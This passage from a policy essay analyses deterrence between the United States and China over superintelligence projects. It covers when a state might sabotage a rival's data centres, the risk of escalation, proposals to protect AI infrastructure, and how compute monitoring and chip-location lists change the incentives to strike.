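Less effective sabotage is also less tempting. If a strike prevents only half the loss in the first example, *e* falls to 0.5 and the threshold for striking doubles to 60%. The state, whose best evidence suggests a 50% chance of a real bid, would not strike.

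Still, a delay may be enough. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the threat to a state comes from the gap between its rival's AI and its own. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in early 2025, so a six-month delay to American projects could have closed the gap if China's own work had continued undisturbed, which is unlikely after an attack on the United States.

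Bombing a data centre would rarely destroy every copy of a model's weights, and Wildeford and Delaney expect the owner to resume training elsewhere. But a recursion needs thousands of copies running at once, so an attacker who destroyed enough chips could stop it even if the weights survived. Those chips would be hard to find, because public evidence does not show which buildings most of them are in.

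If China could steal the leading American models, it would have less to fear from them, which could make an attack less necessary. Delaney doubts that theft would be enough, because China might lack the chips to compete even with identical models.

### Whether the threat would cause the war

Rehman and colleagues feared that mutual threats over something so hard to judge would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this balance could fail: each side thinks the other will attack if it believes superintelligence is close, so each considers attacking first. The situation resembles Schelling's example of the armed burglar, except that the householder cannot tell whether the burglar has a gun. Burdette and Demelash add, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI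 for itself as well as to deny them to a rival.

The victim of sabotage might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and if Washington expected them to make that choice, it would ignore China's threat of sabotage.

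Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from building superintelligence and would exist without their policy. They expect that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, would consider outright war if those countries lost hope of sabotaging or stealing a rival's models. They are right that the temptation to attack does not depend on anyone's doctrine. However, their recommendations would make attacks easier for both sides, because a state following them would prepare its sabotage and leave its own data centres exposed. Agreed steps and regular talks would make some misunderstandings less likely. Nobody can say with confidence which effect would be larger.

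Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack now. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if they expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage.

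Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these puts the chance of all three at about 25%. If each estimate were ten points higher, the result would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%. Even at the low figure, sabotage between nuclear powers would be likely enough to plan for.

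### Protecting data centres or leaving them exposed

RAND researchers have since proposed the opposite approach. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to hide, disperse and fortify its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify a war. He also finds little sign that officials in either country currently fear sudden defeat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

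Stronger protection lowers *e*, which makes attacks less attractive. But if it stops cyberattacks and covert sabotage but not missiles, it removes a rival's milder options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that deterrence would then depend entirely on threats of missile attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would also take heavy fortification as evidence of hostile intent. The RAND approach is safer if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, but if he is wrong, a rival that sees a sudden leap behind strong defences will have only its most dangerous options left.

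A state can also try to reduce *L*, the loss its rivals expect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure countries that might otherwise be tempted to start a preventive war. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern a model's behaviour. Delaney mentions a similar idea but doubts that such promises would bind a country that had become too powerful for anyone to punish. Rivals would also need to check that the model in use was the one they had read about.

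### Evidence for inspectors, addresses for missiles

A state deciding whether to strike needs to know what its rival's chips are doing, and it could find out by monitoring compute. If better evidence cut the error rate in the first example from 20% to 5%, needless strikes over 100 cases would fall from 16 to four, and missed bids from four to one. The rival would then face a 95% chance of a strike if it made a real bid, which should deter it even if stopping is worth nothing. Delaney thinks such verification is crucial to whether deterrence could last for years, because without it each side would feel pressure to break out first.

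Monitoring also helps an attacker find targets. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, would require every country to list its chips and the buildings that hold them. If knowing the chips' locations raised *e* from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold for a strike would fall from 60% to 33%.

The effect of a list of chip addresses depends on what else the monitoring reveals. With the better evidence, the chance of a real bid is 83% when the warning sign appears and about 1% when it does not, so the state makes the same decision with or without the list. With the poorer evidence, the chance is 50%, and the state would wait without the list but attack with it. The addresses are therefore most dangerous when inspectors know where the chips are but not what they are used for.

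Monitoring is likely to develop in the same order, since counting and locating chips is easier than checking what they compute. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so declaring those would tell an attacker little new. Declaring smaller sites would reveal more. A joint secretariat could keep their addresses confidential and tell the two governments only whether the totals matched, releasing an address if a site failed a check, though neither government could be sure that the secretariat had no spies.

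Abecassis would avoid part of this problem by drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could see a violation long before it became an emergency, and a government could respond with sanctions instead of missiles. But the earlier line would also stop a good deal of useful AI, and both governments would have to accept that loss before they had any proof of danger.
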